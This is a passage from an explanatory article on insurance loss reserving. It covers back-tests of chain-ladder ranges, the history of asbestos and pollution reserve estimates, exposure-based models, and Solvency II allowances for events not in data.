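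| Assumed variance | Outcomes in range, simulated triangles | Outcomes in range, Schedule P | Median width, Schedule P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the expected payment | 91.5% | 50.7% | 122% |
| Proportional to a power of the expected payment | 93.2% | 55.2% | 119% |
| A term in the expected payment plus a term in its square | 84.9% | 51.7% | 103% |

The ranges worked fairly well on the simulated triangles, which developed the way chain-ladder assumes. On real insurers, they contained only about half the outcomes, even though the typical range was wider than the total the insurer eventually paid. The misses were also lopsided. With the first variance assumption, 44% of portfolios paid less than the bottom of the range and 5% paid more than the top, whereas a reliable 95% range would have 2.5% on each side.

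A quarter of the portfolios had payments in at most 16 of the triangle's 55 cells. When Van Oirbeek kept only portfolios with payments in at least half the cells, more outcomes fell within the ranges, but 28% were still below the first bootstrap's range and only 6% were above it. So thin data account for part of the problem.

### A wrong centre and a wider range

To see what could produce such lopsided misses, Van Oirbeek simulated claims that begin to fall late in the triangle. If t is the calendar year, counted from 1, the simulation multiplies the claim rate by

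exp(−δ × max(0, t − 7))

Nothing changes in the first seven years. With δ = 0.10, claims then fall by about 10% a year. They reach 74% of the original rate in year 10, the latest year in the triangle, and 30% in year 19, the last year of the forecast. Most of the data come from before the change, so the development factors are too high.

With δ = 0.10, the centres of the ranges were typically 27% to 35% above what the insurer paid, depending on the method. With δ = 0.20, they were 57% to 69% too high. In that case, 31% of the outcomes fell below the first bootstrap's range, compared with 3% without the drift.

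A different variance assumption can't correct an estimate that is too high, because it only changes the width of the range around it. Suppose the chain-ladder reserve is $100 million and the insurer ends up paying $70 million. A range of $80 million to $120 million excludes the outcome. A wider range of $65 million to $135 million includes it, but the estimate is still $30 million too high, and the $15 million added at the top serves no purpose.

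Using premiums didn't correct the centre either. On 286 portfolios, Van Oirbeek tied the level of each accident year to its premium through a common expected loss ratio, similar to the prior in Bornhuetter–Ferguson. The ranges became slightly narrower, and the share of outcomes inside them fell from 72.0% to 68.2%.

The simulated drift produces errors in the same direction as the real ones, but the study doesn't isolate what caused the real errors. Claim numbers and claim sizes did change in the late 1990s, which is consistent with drift. But the median Schedule P forecast was about 43% above the outcome (100 ÷ 70). In the simulation, an error that large would require a fall of between 10% and 18% a year for more than a decade, which seems too steep to be the whole explanation.

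Part of the error may come from how the study selected portfolios, since requiring a chain-ladder reserve above $100,000 favours portfolios where the forecast happened to be high. But selection can't explain most of the error. When the study instead selected portfolios by what they later paid, which favours high outcomes, the chain-ladder reserve was still too high for 70% of them. Recoveries also affect the result, because the outcomes include them and the fitted data don't. Van Oirbeek leaves two checks for future work, a model that allows for calendar-year effects and a test on data from 1998 to 2007.

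### Earlier back-tests

Earlier researchers had also found fault with the standard models. Meyers (2021), in *Stochastic Loss Reserving Using Bayesian MCMC Models*, the second edition of a 2015 monograph, tested Mack's model on reported claims and a bootstrap on payments. In earlier slides, Meyers (2013) explained how to judge a model by finding the percentile of the predicted range at which each insurer's outcome fell. If the model is right, these percentiles are evenly spread, so about 20 out of 200 insurers should land in the lowest tenth.

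Meyers tested 50 insurers in each of four lines, giving 200 outcomes. With that many outcomes, a model fails if the expected and actual shares of outcomes below any percentile differ by more than 9.6 percentage points. For example, a model would fail if 35% of outcomes fell below its 25th percentile, a gap of 10 points. Meyers then proposed models that did better than the two standard ones. One feature he examined was correlation between accident years, which Mack's third assumption rules out. His triangles and Van Oirbeek's come from the same database, so the two tests aren't independent evidence.

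In *Back-Testing the ODP Bootstrap of the Paid Chain-Ladder Model*, Leong, Wang and Chen (2014) tested the kind of bootstrap in the first row of the table on a longer record, covering hundreds of US companies over three decades. They found that it underestimated the risk in reserves. One of their two proposed corrections estimates how the bias of chain-ladder changes over the underwriting cycle, in which insurers alternate between cutting prices to win business and raising them again. If the bias depends on the cycle, the overestimates for accident years 1988 to 1997 don't show that chain-ladder is cautious in general. Insurers' reserves for accident years 1997 to 2001, for example, were far too low.

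These tests reveal little about unrecognized causes. Such a cause would have pushed payments above the predicted range, and in Van Oirbeek's data most of the misses were below it. But that test follows each accident year for only ten years, so it would miss a disease claim made in 2010 against a 1990 policy. All 452 portfolios also cover the same calendar years, so they provide hundreds of examples of ordinary reserving error but only one period in which a large new cause could have appeared.

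### Older accident years that kept getting worse

Susan Forray of the consulting firm Milliman also looked at the "prior" row. By 2011, US insurers had cut their estimates of past claims five years in a row, releasing more than $50 billion of reserves, and appeared to have been too cautious. In *Mind the Gap*, Forray split these changes by accident year. The table gives some of the results in billions of dollars, with a plus sign where insurers had to add to their reserves.

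| Calendar year | Accident years 2000 and earlier | Accident years 2001 and later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | +21.2 | +1.6 | +22.8 |
| 2004 | +16.7 | −6.2 | +10.5 |
| 2006 | +7.3 | −14.1 | −6.8 |
| 2008 | +3.2 | −17.7 | −14.5 |
| 2010 | +5.0 | −15.3 | −10.3 |

Insurers added to reserves for older accident years in every year from 2001 to 2010, whether total reserves rose or fell. Forray found the same pattern throughout the available history and concluded that the industry had held too little for most of it. At the end of 2000, insurers held $345 billion for claims and legal costs. Over the next ten years, they had to add $107 billion, or 31%, for those accident years.

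Reserves that look more than adequate after five years can prove too low after ten. By 2000, insurers had released $25.5 billion of the reserves they held at the end of 1995, but by the end of 2005 they had added $30.8 billion back.

Forray and Van Oirbeek measured different things, so their findings don't contradict each other. Van Oirbeek compared a formula with ten years of payments, while Forray followed the reserves that insurers held, including those for policies sold decades earlier. According to Forray, asbestos and pollution were the leading cause of the additions to those reserves. Nearly all of those losses fell on policies from before 1985, when the standard liability policy gained an exclusion for pollution, so a back-test that begins with accident year 1988 leaves out most of them.

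### Estimates of asbestos losses, 1990 to 2025

In 1990 the Latent Claims Working Party believed that about 150,000 people had filed asbestos injury claims in the United States, with about 2,000 new claims arriving each month and no sign of a slowdown. Average compensation was more than $80,000, and defence costs might be about as much again. On those figures, existing claims would cost roughly $24 billion, and each further year at that rate would add nearly $4 billion. The working party thought that the insured cost could reach "some tens of billions of dollars". It added that the main producers might use up their insurance before the claims stopped, which would limit what insurers paid.

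AM Best, an insurance rating agency, has since published its own estimates of what US insurers will ultimately pay for asbestos claims, after reinsurance.

| Date of estimate | Ultimate asbestos loss |
|---|---|
| 1997 | $40 billion |
| May 2001 | $65 billion |
| December 2009 | $75 billion |
| December 2012 | $85 billion |
| November 2016 | $100 billion |
| December 2025 | $100 billion |

Insurance Journal's *A.M. Best Foresees Asbestos, Environmental Losses* (2001) reported the first increase. Payments in the preceding years would have given little warning of it. PropertyCasualty360's *Reinsurers May Be Spared Asbestos Claims* (2001) shows that the industry's asbestos payments fell from $1.3 billion in 1995 to $1.0 billion in 1998, then rose by about half in 1999 and 2000. The number of companies being sued also grew, from about 300 in the 1980s to more than 2,000 by 2001. The American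 Academy of Actuaries (2003) cited a count of 8,400 by the research organization RAND, which found at least one defendant in nearly every US industry.

Milliman's *Asbestos A moving target* gave a similar figure in 2001, estimating losses of $100 billion for insurers worldwide, including $70 billion for US insurers. That was still well below AM Best's later estimates for US insurers alone.

Altonji (2010) gave AM Best's explanation for the 2009 increase in *Asbestos and Pollution*. Annual losses had stayed high, and more of the claims were for mesothelioma, a cancer closely linked to asbestos. Laws that limited lawsuits were losing some of their effect. Claims were also shifting away from product claims, which may matter because many policies cap total payments for harm from products. Insurance Journal (2016) quotes AM Best attributing the 2016 increase to better treatments, earlier diagnosis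 and changing litigation strategies.

The later increases partly reflected the rate at which insurers were recognizing losses. By December 2012 insurers had paid or reserved $74 billion, according to Canadian Underwriter's *A.M. Best revises estimate for U.S. asbestos insurance losses to $85 billion* (2012), and they were recognizing about $2 billion of new losses a year. At that rate, losses would reach the new estimate in five or six years, and AM Best raised it again after four.

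The newest estimate may also prove too low. AM Best's *Asbestos & Environmental Reserves Continue on a Steady Decline*, from December 2025, keeps it at $100 billion and reports that insurers have yet to fund about $3 billion of that. But insurers recognized $1.5 billion of new asbestos losses in 2024, 37% more than in 2023, and two more years at that rate would use up the $3 billion. AM Best had also found only $3 billion unfunded when its estimate was $65 billion, according to World Insurance Report's *US asbestos losses almost “fully funded”*, and it later raised that estimate to $100 billion.

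Stern and Wang (2026), in *Snapshot Of Recent Trends In Asbestos Litigation 2026 Update*, found from companies' own accounts that the average cost of resolving an asbestos claim fell by 29% in 2025, the first fall in eight years. But new US cases of mesothelioma rose by 7% in 2023, the latest year with available data.

### How much came from new causes

Forray estimates that the $107 billion shortfall in the reserves of 2000 would have been about half as large without asbestos and pollution claims. S&P Global (2026) also associates much of the reserve strengthening of the early 2000s with these claims. The rest of the shortfall had more familiar causes. In workers' compensation, adjusters typically based case estimates on current medical technology and often allowed nothing for new treatments or rising medical costs. Some insurers also set low reserves after a period of price-cutting, and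 construction defect claims emerged late.

On a strict definition, almost none of the asbestos half of the shortfall came from a cause that was still unrecognized when insurers set their reserves in 2000. Everyone in the industry knew about asbestos by then, and the working party had described the claims in detail ten years earlier. Insurers had underestimated how many people would claim, whom they would sue and what the courts would award.

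That definition may be too strict for an individual insurer. The working party mentions claims involving tyre makers, who used asbestos in a moulding powder. An insurer of such a company could have known that asbestos producers were liable without suspecting that its own customer would be too. Thousands of companies became defendants after 2000, so many insurers must have been in that position. The share of the $107 billion that came from new causes could therefore be between almost nothing and about half, depending on whether a newly liable industry counts as a new cause.

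The clearer failure came decades earlier, when insurers sold the policies and presumably reserved little or nothing for asbestos disease or cleaning up old waste sites. AM Best's current totals, $100 billion for asbestos and $46 billion for pollution, give a rough idea of what those reserves left out. But the totals also reflect inflation, legal costs and court decisions that extended coverage, such as *Keene* (1981), which let an asbestos company claim on policies from many years.

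Reserves can fall short even without a new cause of loss. AM Best's *U.S. Director & Officers’ Liability Remains Profitable, But Warning Signs Are Evident*, from June 2026, found that insurers had set aside too little for the 2023 and 2024 accident years on policies that protect company directors against lawsuits. It mentions rising claim costs, falling prices and social inflation, but no new type of claim.

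### Feared losses that stayed small

Asbestos is famous because it cost so much. People are less likely to remember a cause that worried insurers but produced few claims, so a list of well-known disasters overstates how often such worries come true.

The number of people exposed was a poor guide to the cost of Agent Orange and asbestos claims. Agent Orange, a chemical the US Army used to strip leaves from trees in Vietnam, could have become a much larger loss. The Latent Claims Working Party reports that about 3.5 million servicemen served in or near the combat area while the army was using such chemicals. In 1984 the manufacturers settled a class action for $180 million, or about $51 per serviceman, without accepting that the chemicals had caused any illness. By the working party's figures, up to 13 million American workers and family members breathed asbestos dust between 1940 and 1980,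 and a loss of $100 billion comes to about $7,700 for each of them. The comparison is crude, since many of the servicemen may have had little contact with the chemicals and the dollars come from different decades.

Asbestos in buildings also cost insurers less than it might have. In 1990 the working party cited an estimate that removing it from US public and commercial buildings would cost more than $50 billion, and expected building owners to claim on their insurance. About eleven years later, Milliman estimated insurers' ultimate worldwide losses from asbestos at $5 billion for property claims and $95 billion for injuries. The $50 billion and $5 billion estimates aren't directly comparable, because the first included any removal costs that owners had to bear themselves. But an actuary who had reserved for most of the $50 billion would have set aside far too much.

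Estimates for pollution fell as well. AM Best cut its figure from $56 billion to $42 billion in 2009. Altonji explained that annual losses had been declining, insurers had settled most of the largest cases, and some had bought back their old policies. The estimate has since risen to $46 billion, still below its 2001 level.

To work out how often a feared cause becomes a large loss, an actuary would need a list of fears written down before anyone knew the outcome. The list would include AIDS, which the working party discussed in 1990, and the two examples Forray gave in 2011, climate change and defective Chinese drywall. It could correct the exaggeration that comes from relying on famous cases. But it would omit causes nobody had thought of, as was once true of asbestos, so it couldn't show how many unrecognized causes are already producing losses.

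## Estimating from exposure once a cause is recognized

Once someone has identified a cause of loss, an actuary can estimate losses from the number of people it may have harmed instead of from the claims made so far. An exposure model multiplies the number of people exposed by the share who will fall ill, the share of those who will claim, and the average cost of a claim. The actuary then works out how much of the total falls on the insurer's policies. PropertyCasualty360's *Analyzing Reserves* (2004) reported almost universal agreement that insurers with large asbestos liabilities needed this kind of analysis.

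Triangles work poorly for asbestos even when an insurer has plenty of claims, partly because diseases that develop slowly have no clear accident year. Madigan and Metzner, in *Reserving for Asbestos Liabilities*, add that an insurer can't tie its asbestos payments to one policy and may not have a record of the policies it sold in 1950.

### The dust claims, worked from exposure

At the end of year 5, insurer B had 160 million in dust claims on file, and its triangle couldn't show whether the wave of claims was over or just beginning. Suppose B's actuary now asks the factories how many people worked with the dust, and asks medical researchers how many of them are likely to fall ill. The figures below are illustrative and treat the factories as a single policyholder.

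| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who breathed the dust in years 1 to 4 | 40,000 | 40,000 workers |
| Share who will fall ill | 10% | 4,000 ill |
| Share of those who will claim | 50% | 2,000 claims |
| Average cost of a claim | 400,000 | 800 million |
| Cost for each of the four policy years | equal split | 200 million |
| Deductible, which the factories pay | first 40 million a year | 160 million left |
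| Limit on B's cover | 300 million a year | not reached |
| B's total for four policy years | 4 × 160 million | 640 million |

B has already recorded 160 million, so it needs another 480 million for dust claims, plus 221.2 million for ordinary claims.

The actuary also needs to know when people will fall ill. Suppose the research suggests that 40% of the illnesses appear by the end of year 5 and 20% in each of the next three years. Year 5 claims then cost 320 million. The factories pay the first 160 million (40 million per policy year) and B pays the other 160 million, which matches its records. B also pays 160 million in each of the next three years.

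The answer is only as good as the assumptions. The next table varies two of them and gives B's total cost in millions.

| Share who fall ill | 25% of them claim | 50% claim | 75% claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 160 | 480 | 800 |
| 10% | 240 | 640 | 1,040 |
| 12% | 320 | 800 | 1,200 |

B has already received every dust claim it will ever get in the top left cell, but fewer than a quarter of them in the bottom right cell. The range is still very wide, but the actuary now knows which facts would narrow it and can look for them without waiting for more claims.

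B's cost also doesn't rise in proportion to the claims, because of the deductible and the limit. If 10% of workers fall ill, doubling the share of them who claim from 25% to 50% raises B's cost from 240 to 640 million, because the factories pay the same deductible either way. The limit saves B 80 million in the bottom right cell.

### British asbestos claims

A group of British actuaries has used this kind of model since 2004 to estimate what asbestos claims will cost employers' liability insurers. The model starts from projected deaths from mesothelioma, which accounts for over 90% of the cost in the group's latest estimate. According to *UK Asbestos Working Party Update 2020* (2024), the group's 2004 estimate was £4 billion to £10 billion. In 2009 its central estimate was £11.3 billion for 2009 to 2050, with alternative scenarios of around £5 billion and £35 billion. The latest central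 estimate is £4.9 billion for 2020 to 2060, with scenarios from £3.5 billion to £12.1 billion. The estimate has fallen since 2009 partly because insurers had paid some of the claims by 2020.

The medical part of the model was fairly accurate. Total male deaths over ten years were close to the 2009 projection. The government's later model estimated a peak of 2,035 deaths in 2014, two years earlier and 3% higher than before. A separate model that uses no exposure data, and projects deaths much as chain-ladder projects claims, estimated a peak of 2,079 deaths in 2017. After decades of recorded deaths, the exposure data made little difference to the estimated peak.

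The share of sufferers who claim was much harder to predict. In 2004 the group's figures implied that only a third of people dying of mesothelioma were claiming, and the group assumed this share wouldn't change. It then rose sharply. In 2009 the group assumed the share would keep rising, but it didn't, and more recently it has fallen slightly at any given age. The latest central estimate uses a constant share at each age, though one scenario includes another sudden jump.

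### Which policies pay

The last steps in the model depend on law as well as arithmetic. Madigan and Metzner give the example of a company that pays $100 million in compensation to 1,000 people for exposure over ten years. Its policies each have a limit of $5 million a year for harm from products, so insurers owe $50 million if its products injured the claimants. If the claimants were its own workers, that limit may not apply, and insurers could owe the full $100 million.

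Cross and Doucette, in *Measurement of Asbestos Bodily Injury Liabilities*, work through these steps for an invented reinsurer. They project each policyholder's claims, spread the cost over the years of cover, and calculate how much falls within each of the reinsurer's policies. Their selected estimate for a sample of 15 policyholders is $153 million. They then vary the growth in claim costs (0% or 5% a year) and the number of years whose policies have to pay (15 or 25). The resulting estimates span about $50 million, and the growth rate alone accounts for about $20 million of that.

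Cross and Doucette also show that, under their assumptions, one of the newest policies reaches its final cost sooner than most of the older ones. How fast a policy develops depends on its limits and on how much other cover must pay first. An actuary who applied a development factor for the policy's age would miss these differences.

### Known and unknown policyholders

An insurer can build such a model only for policyholders it knows are involved. Madigan and Metzner therefore estimate known and unknown sources of liability separately. The known sources are policyholders that already face asbestos claims. The actuary models future claims individually for the largest of these, using what the claims staff know about each case, and can group the smaller ones.

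The unknown sources are policyholders that the insurer doesn't yet connect with asbestos. Madigan and Metzner use the term "pure" IBNR only for claims from these policyholders. They warn that a model of the known policyholders "provides no information" about the unknown ones. Asbestos claims later spread to thousands more companies, so an insurer that modelled only the companies it knew about in 1982 could have left out most of those that were sued later.

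Some unknown policyholders are easier to find than others. If other people have already sued a company, the insurer can look for its name in old policy records. It can then estimate the cost from a burn rate, the share of available cover that claims have used up at similar companies. In one of Madigan and Metzner's examples, 20 policyholders had reported losses in 1995, and $6 million of the projected cost fell within the first $500,000 of cover for each:

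burn rate = $6 million ÷ (20 × $500,000) = 60%

The same calculation for ten years of reports gives only 16%, so the choice of years matters a great deal.

Companies that nobody has sued yet aren't on any list. If the insurer has good records of how often new defendants appear, it can project that rate forward. Otherwise, Madigan and Metzner see little alternative to adding a percentage by judgement. They calculate that setting pure IBNR at 50% of the IBNER on known policyholders is equivalent to assuming another 2,000 to 6,000 defendants. A number of defendants is easier to debate than an arbitrary percentage, though there is little evidence for choosing between 2,000 and 6,000.

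### Survival ratios and market shares

Actuaries also use quicker benchmarks, which Madigan and Metzner call "extremely crude". They recommend them for checking a reserve rather than setting one. The survival ratio is the number of years a reserve would last at the recent rate of payment:

survival ratio = reserve ÷ average annual payment

An insurer with a reserve of $6 million and average annual payments of $1 million has a survival ratio of 6. Suppose that average comes from payments of $0.8 million, $1.0 million and $1.2 million over the last three years. If payments keep rising by $0.2 million a year, the insurer will pay $1.4 million, $1.6 million and $1.8 million over the next three years, leaving $1.2 million for the fourth year, when it needs $2.0 million. The reserve will last about 3.6 years instead of 6.

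The survival ratio was also misleading for US insurers. In the industry figures that Madigan and Metzner reproduce, insurers held $18.7 billion for asbestos at the end of 1997, before reinsurance, and had paid $2.25 billion that year, which gives a survival ratio of 8.3. At the 1997 rate, they would have used 48% of the reserve over the next four years, but they paid $14.4 billion, or 77% of it. The ratio can also mislead in the other direction, because an insurer that settles claims early has high payments for a while even though it will owe less later.

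The market-share method multiplies an estimate of the whole industry's future losses by the insurer's share of them. Madigan and Metzner apply it to an invented "Company A", which had made 0.06% of the industry's asbestos payments by the end of 2000. Its recent share was higher, so they choose a range of 0.07% to 0.10%. The published estimates they use imply that the industry still had $33 billion to $48 billion to pay. Multiplying these figures gives Company A a liability of $23 million to $48 million, but the paper gives $8.75 million to $29 million, which doesn't follow from its inputs. The corrected range lies entirely above the overall range of $7 million to $20 million that Madigan and Metzner go on to suggest for the company.

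Any error in the industry estimate also carries over to every insurer that uses it. One of the paper's sources was AM Best's estimate of $65 billion, which AM Best has since raised to $100 billion.

### The 1996 procedure for reinsurers

A reinsurer has less information than the insurers it covers, and it may hear about their claims late. Haidu (1996), in *Estimating a Reinsurer's Liabilities For Asbestos and Environmental Losses*, describes a procedure for this situation, which he says also works for other latent losses that history can't accurately portray. It has four steps:

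1. For each reported claim, the reinsurer's own staff estimate the likely cost, including the chance that the policy covers it. They don't rely only on the insurer's figure.
2. The actuary arranges the claims by the year in which the reinsurer heard about them, and uses chain-ladder to project the final cost of each report year.
3. The actuary divides that cost by the total limits of the policies involved. In Haidu's hypothetical data for 1990, the result is 14,706 ÷ 45,670, or 32%.
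4. The actuary assumes what limits and percentages future report years will have, and multiplies them to get the pure IBNR.

Swiss Re warned that a triangle by notification date leaves out claims not yet notified. Haidu estimates these claims from assumptions about future reports. In his low scenario, the policy limits in new reports start at 33,572 in 1996 and fall by 5% a year for 15 years, while the percentage drops from 25% to 12%. In his high scenario, the limits start at 44,198 and fall at the same rate for 25 years, while the percentage drops from 27% to 3%. The pure IBNR is 70,974 in the low scenario and 112,399 in the high one. Haidu doesn't give the units, which are probably thousands of dollars.

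Both scenarios assume that new reports decline from 1996 onwards. Haidu had good reasons to assume this, because asbestos use was restricted, newer policies excluded pollution, and the most serious claims tended to come first. But he also noticed that lawyers were turning to minor defendants as the major ones ran out of insurance, and suggested that reports from minor defendants might speed up. A few years later, the industry's asbestos payments rose. Haidu's example is hypothetical, so nobody can check it against an outcome, but a reinsurer that had treated the high scenario as a ceiling might well have reserved too little.

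### When an exposure model can start

The main advantage of an exposure model is that much of the information it needs exists before the claims do. Employers know how many people they employed, manufacturers know how much they sold, and insurers can read their policies. If the medical study of the dust had appeared at the end of year 4, before the first claim, chain-ladder and Bornhuetter–Ferguson would still have given an estimate of zero for B's dust losses, while an exposure model with the central assumptions would have given 640 million.

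For slow diseases, the warning period could be much longer. Cross and Doucette report that mesothelioma generally appears 15 to 50 years after a person first breathes asbestos. US workers had filed workers' compensation claims for asbestos disease since the 1950s, and the first significant lawsuit against manufacturers came in 1970. Liability insurers could therefore have started counting exposed workers well before the mass claims of around 1980.

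Counting the exposed people wouldn't have been enough, because the share who will fall ill has to be estimated from studies of people who are already ill. Soon after a cause is recognized, researchers may have studied only a few patients for a short time. Even the British asbestos model has little data on deaths after age 85 or on the effects of exposure after 1970.

Before the discovery, the actuary can't fill in even the first row of the table, because B has no reason to ask who breathed the dust. An exposure model can shorten the period in which an insurer reserves nothing for a new cause, but it can't end that period before someone identifies the cause. Any earlier allowance has to come from another method.

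## Adding an allowance for events not in the data

An insurer can also add an amount to its reserve for losses that nobody has identified. Solvency II, the European Union's insurance rules, in effect requires this because it bases reserves on everything that might happen, including things that have never happened. Actuaries use the term "events not in data" (ENID) for possible future outcomes that are absent from the data used to set reserves. These outcomes are not necessarily rare or extreme. Examples include a hidden cause such as the dust and a court ruling that makes ordinary claims more expensive.

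### An average over everything that could happen

The Solvency II Directive defines an insurer's best estimate as the "probability-weighted average of future cash-flows", discounted for interest. A working party of Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries compared this with the accounting rules of the time, which only required the estimate to cover reasonably foreseeable outcomes (Dreksler, Allen and colleagues, 2015, *Solvency II Technical Provisions for General Insurers*).

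Take the earlier example in which insurer B's ordinary claims will cost 204.8 million and there is a 10% chance that a hidden cause adds 160 million. If nobody could reasonably foresee the hidden cause, the accounting estimate is 204.8 million. The probability-weighted average, before discounting, is

0.9 × 204.8 + 0.1 × 364.8 = 220.8

The reserve therefore needs another 16 million, although 204.8 million is still by far the most likely outcome. In practice, B's actuary would not be given the 10%, and finding a substitute for it is most of the difficulty.

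Solvency II splits the best estimate into two parts. The claims provision covers events that have already happened, reported or not, so it includes IBNR. The premium provision covers future events on policies the insurer is already committed to. Claims for an undiscovered disease caused by exposure to dust last year belong in the claims provision, while claims from an earthquake next year belong in the premium provision. Either provision may need an allowance for events not in data (ENID).

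The allowance belongs in the probability-weighted estimate and isn't meant as a margin for caution. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, tells its insurers to remove any prudence in their accounting reserves above that estimate. An insurer could add the allowance, remove a larger cautious margin, and end up with a lower reserve than before.

The Directive doesn't mention a separate ENID allowance, and the official texts that followed it weren't consistent. In 2009 a committee of European insurance supervisors advised that models based on past data give averages only for development that resembles the past, so actuaries must use judgement to allow for things such as new latent claims. But the specifications for two later trials of the rules, in 2010 and 2012, said that a method can sometimes allow for all possible scenarios implicitly, and gave chain-ladder as an example. That could be true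 of a triangle that contained a representative sample of every kind of loss, but it was false for B at the end of year 4.

### The UK regulator's position

The UK has kept its own version of these rules since leaving the EU. *SS5/14* (2014) sets out what the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British insurers, expects of general insurers when they calculate reserves and capital. In the current version, which took effect on December 31, 2024, the PRA says that projecting from historical data alone is unlikely to give the average that the rules require, because the data may not represent every possible cash flow or the events that cause them. The PRA also rejects "binary events" and "extreme events", the older names for events missing from an insurer's data, because an event can be missing without being binary or extreme.

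The PRA regards a simple percentage uplift as inadequate unless the insurer can justify it. It also expects an allowance when an actuary removes outliers from the data, unless the insurer has shown that similar events couldn't happen again. B's actuary had good reason to remove the dust claims from the triangle in year 5, but the remaining triangle looks like that of an insurer that has never had claims from a hidden cause. The same is true of a liability triangle that excludes asbestos claims, such as the one Mack used.

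The PRA doesn't prescribe a method. Lloyd's suggested three in its March 2011 guidance, which Dreksler and colleagues reproduce. An insurer could look at how often latent claims had appeared in the past and what they had cost. It could list possible events and give each a probability and a cost. Or it could raise its reserve by a factor calculated from a statistical curve, the approach Lloyd's encouraged. Lloyd's has since issued further editions of the guidance, including one for 2025.

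### A load from the tail of a curve

Lloyd's described the curve method in words and gave no formula. The industry came to favour two approximations. Krvavych (2015) derived both from first principles in *Binary Events Loading for Solvency II Technical Provisions*.

The method assumes that the final cost of the claims, X, follows a lognormal curve, which means that the logarithm of X follows the familiar bell-shaped normal curve. It also assumes that the actuary's data only reflect outcomes up to some level of rarity. If the data cover events that happen at least once in 50 years, the actuary has seen the lowest 98% of the curve, so p = 0.98. The worst 2% of outcomes are missing, which makes the average too low. The derivation has four steps:

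1. Let m be the average of the whole curve and σ the standard deviation of the logarithm of X.
2. The average of the part the actuary has seen is m × Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − σ) ÷ p. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation.
3. Dividing m by that smaller average gives the factor by which the reserve should rise, p ÷ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − σ).
4. The actuary can get σ from the coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation of X divided by its average. On a lognormal curve, σ = √ln(CoV² + 1).

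Subtracting 1 from the factor gives the percentage to add, or load:

load = p ÷ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − √ln(CoV² + 1)) − 1

In Krvavych's example, p is 0.98 and the CoV is 18.5%, so Φ⁻¹(0.98) is 2.054 and σ is 0.183. These give Φ(1.870) = 0.9693, and the load is 0.98 ÷ 0.9693 − 1, or about 1.1%.

This is slightly too low, because the actuary measured the CoV on data without the worst outcomes. Krvavych solved the equations numerically and published a table of corrections. The correction here is a factor of 1.102, which raises the load to 1.2%, or about 2.5 million on B's reserve of 204.8 million. The 18.5% has to come from outside B's data, because the growth factors in B's own triangle don't vary at all. With a CoV of zero, the formula becomes p ÷ p − 1, which gives a load of zero.

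The industry's other approximation replaces the p in the numerator with 1. In the same example it gives 3.2%, and it would add 2% even to a reserve with no uncertainty. In a later presentation, *‘ENID Loading’*, Kirk and Krvavych (2016) found that this version could overstate the load by 65% to 350% for CoVs between 10% and 35% when the data covered 20-year events.

The next table gives the load for other cases, using the more accurate formula and Krvavych's corrections.

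| CoV | Data cover 1-in-20 events | 1-in-50 events | 1-in-100 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 3.1% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 5.2% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 11.1% | 4.8% | 2.6% |

An actuary can therefore produce almost any small percentage by choosing how much of the curve to assume the data cover. Dreksler and colleagues point out that there is usually very little evidence for this choice. Jerome Kirk, who helped to prepare the Lloyd's guidance, recalled starting from the view that the load surely couldn't be large and had to be simple to explain. The first indicative loads, based on market data, were 3% to 5%. But an insurer with a typical CoV of 15% gets a load of 3% only if its data stop at 1-in-12 events, and 5% only if they stop at 1 in 8. Lloyd's had suggested 1 in 200 as a possible cut-off, for consistency with capital requirements, which gives a load below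 0.75%. Kirk and Krvavych still conclude that the original estimates were sensible. That holds for insurers with volatile claims and a short record, but not for one that assumes it can foresee 1-in-200 events.

### Why the curve gives A and B the same load

In the 1.2% example, the missing 2% of outcomes are those above about 306 million. They average about 330 million, which is about 125 million more than the average of the rest, so including them raises the overall average by 2.5 million. Because the actuary fitted the curve to ordinary claims and extended it, these outcomes represent kinds of loss the insurer already knows, with more accidents or larger awards than usual.

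The cost of the dust depends on how many workers breathed it and how dangerous it is, and neither affects the CoV or p. Insurer A, which has the same triangle but no exposed workers, gets the same 2.5 million. The fitted curve gives a total of 364.8 million or more a probability of about 1 in 600, but that probability comes entirely from the spread of burns, falls and similar claims, and would be the same if the dust were harmless.

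An allowance for an unlikely event should be smaller than the event's full cost, so the load isn't wrong just because it is much smaller than B's 160 million shortfall. If the chance of a hidden 160 million loss is 1 in 64, the right amount is 2.5 million. The formula gives the same 2.5 million if the chance is 1 in 10, when the right amount is 16 million.

A different curve doesn't solve this. Krvavych developed a version that drops the lognormal assumption and uses the CoV together with skewness, a measure of how lopsided the outcomes are. In Kirk and Krvavych's table, for a CoV of 30% and data that cover 20-year events, the results rise from 4.4% to 5.6% as the ratio of skewness to CoV goes from 2 to 5.2. This version is useful if an insurer's ordinary claims have a longer tail than the lognormal curve allows, but the actuary still has to estimate the skewness from known losses or assume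 it.

### Listing scenarios

An insurer can instead ask its own staff what might go wrong. Dreksler and colleagues suggest bringing together underwriters, claims managers, actuaries and the people who buy reinsurance, so that the group knows what the policies cover and how claims arise. The group considers possible changes in the law, court awards, catastrophes, policy terms and claims handling. It then estimates the probability and cost of each event, and keeps minutes as evidence for its assumptions.

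Suppose B's staff do this at the end of year 4 and come up with four scenarios. The figures are invented and in millions.

| Scenario | Chance | Effect on reserve | Chance × effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court ruling raises the value of unpaid claims | 5% | +90 | +4.5 |
| A new law revives expired claims | 4% | +50 | +2.0 |
| A substance in customers' factories proves harmful | 2% | +150 | +3.0 |
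| A new claims process reduces settlements | 20% | −15 | −3.0 |
| Total | | | +6.5 |

The last row, the favourable scenario, is needed because Solvency II requires an average over good outcomes as well as bad ones. Dreksler and colleagues stress that an ENID adjustment needn't increase the reserve, since a court or legislature may also decide in the insurer's favour. Without the favourable scenario, B's allowance would be 9.5 million.

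The working party defines the allowance as whatever amount brings the insurer's existing estimate up to one that reflects all possible outcomes, so its size depends on what the existing estimate already includes. In the working party's example, "Blinkered Actuary Re" uses only past data, so it ignores a pending court case and a new claims process that should cut settlements by 5%. "Super Actuary Re" has the same business but has already allowed for the court case. The two need different allowances to reach the same reserve, so comparing those allowances would be misleading. The working party knew of no reliable benchmarks, and Lloyd's had said that its own figures shouldn't be used as benchmarks.

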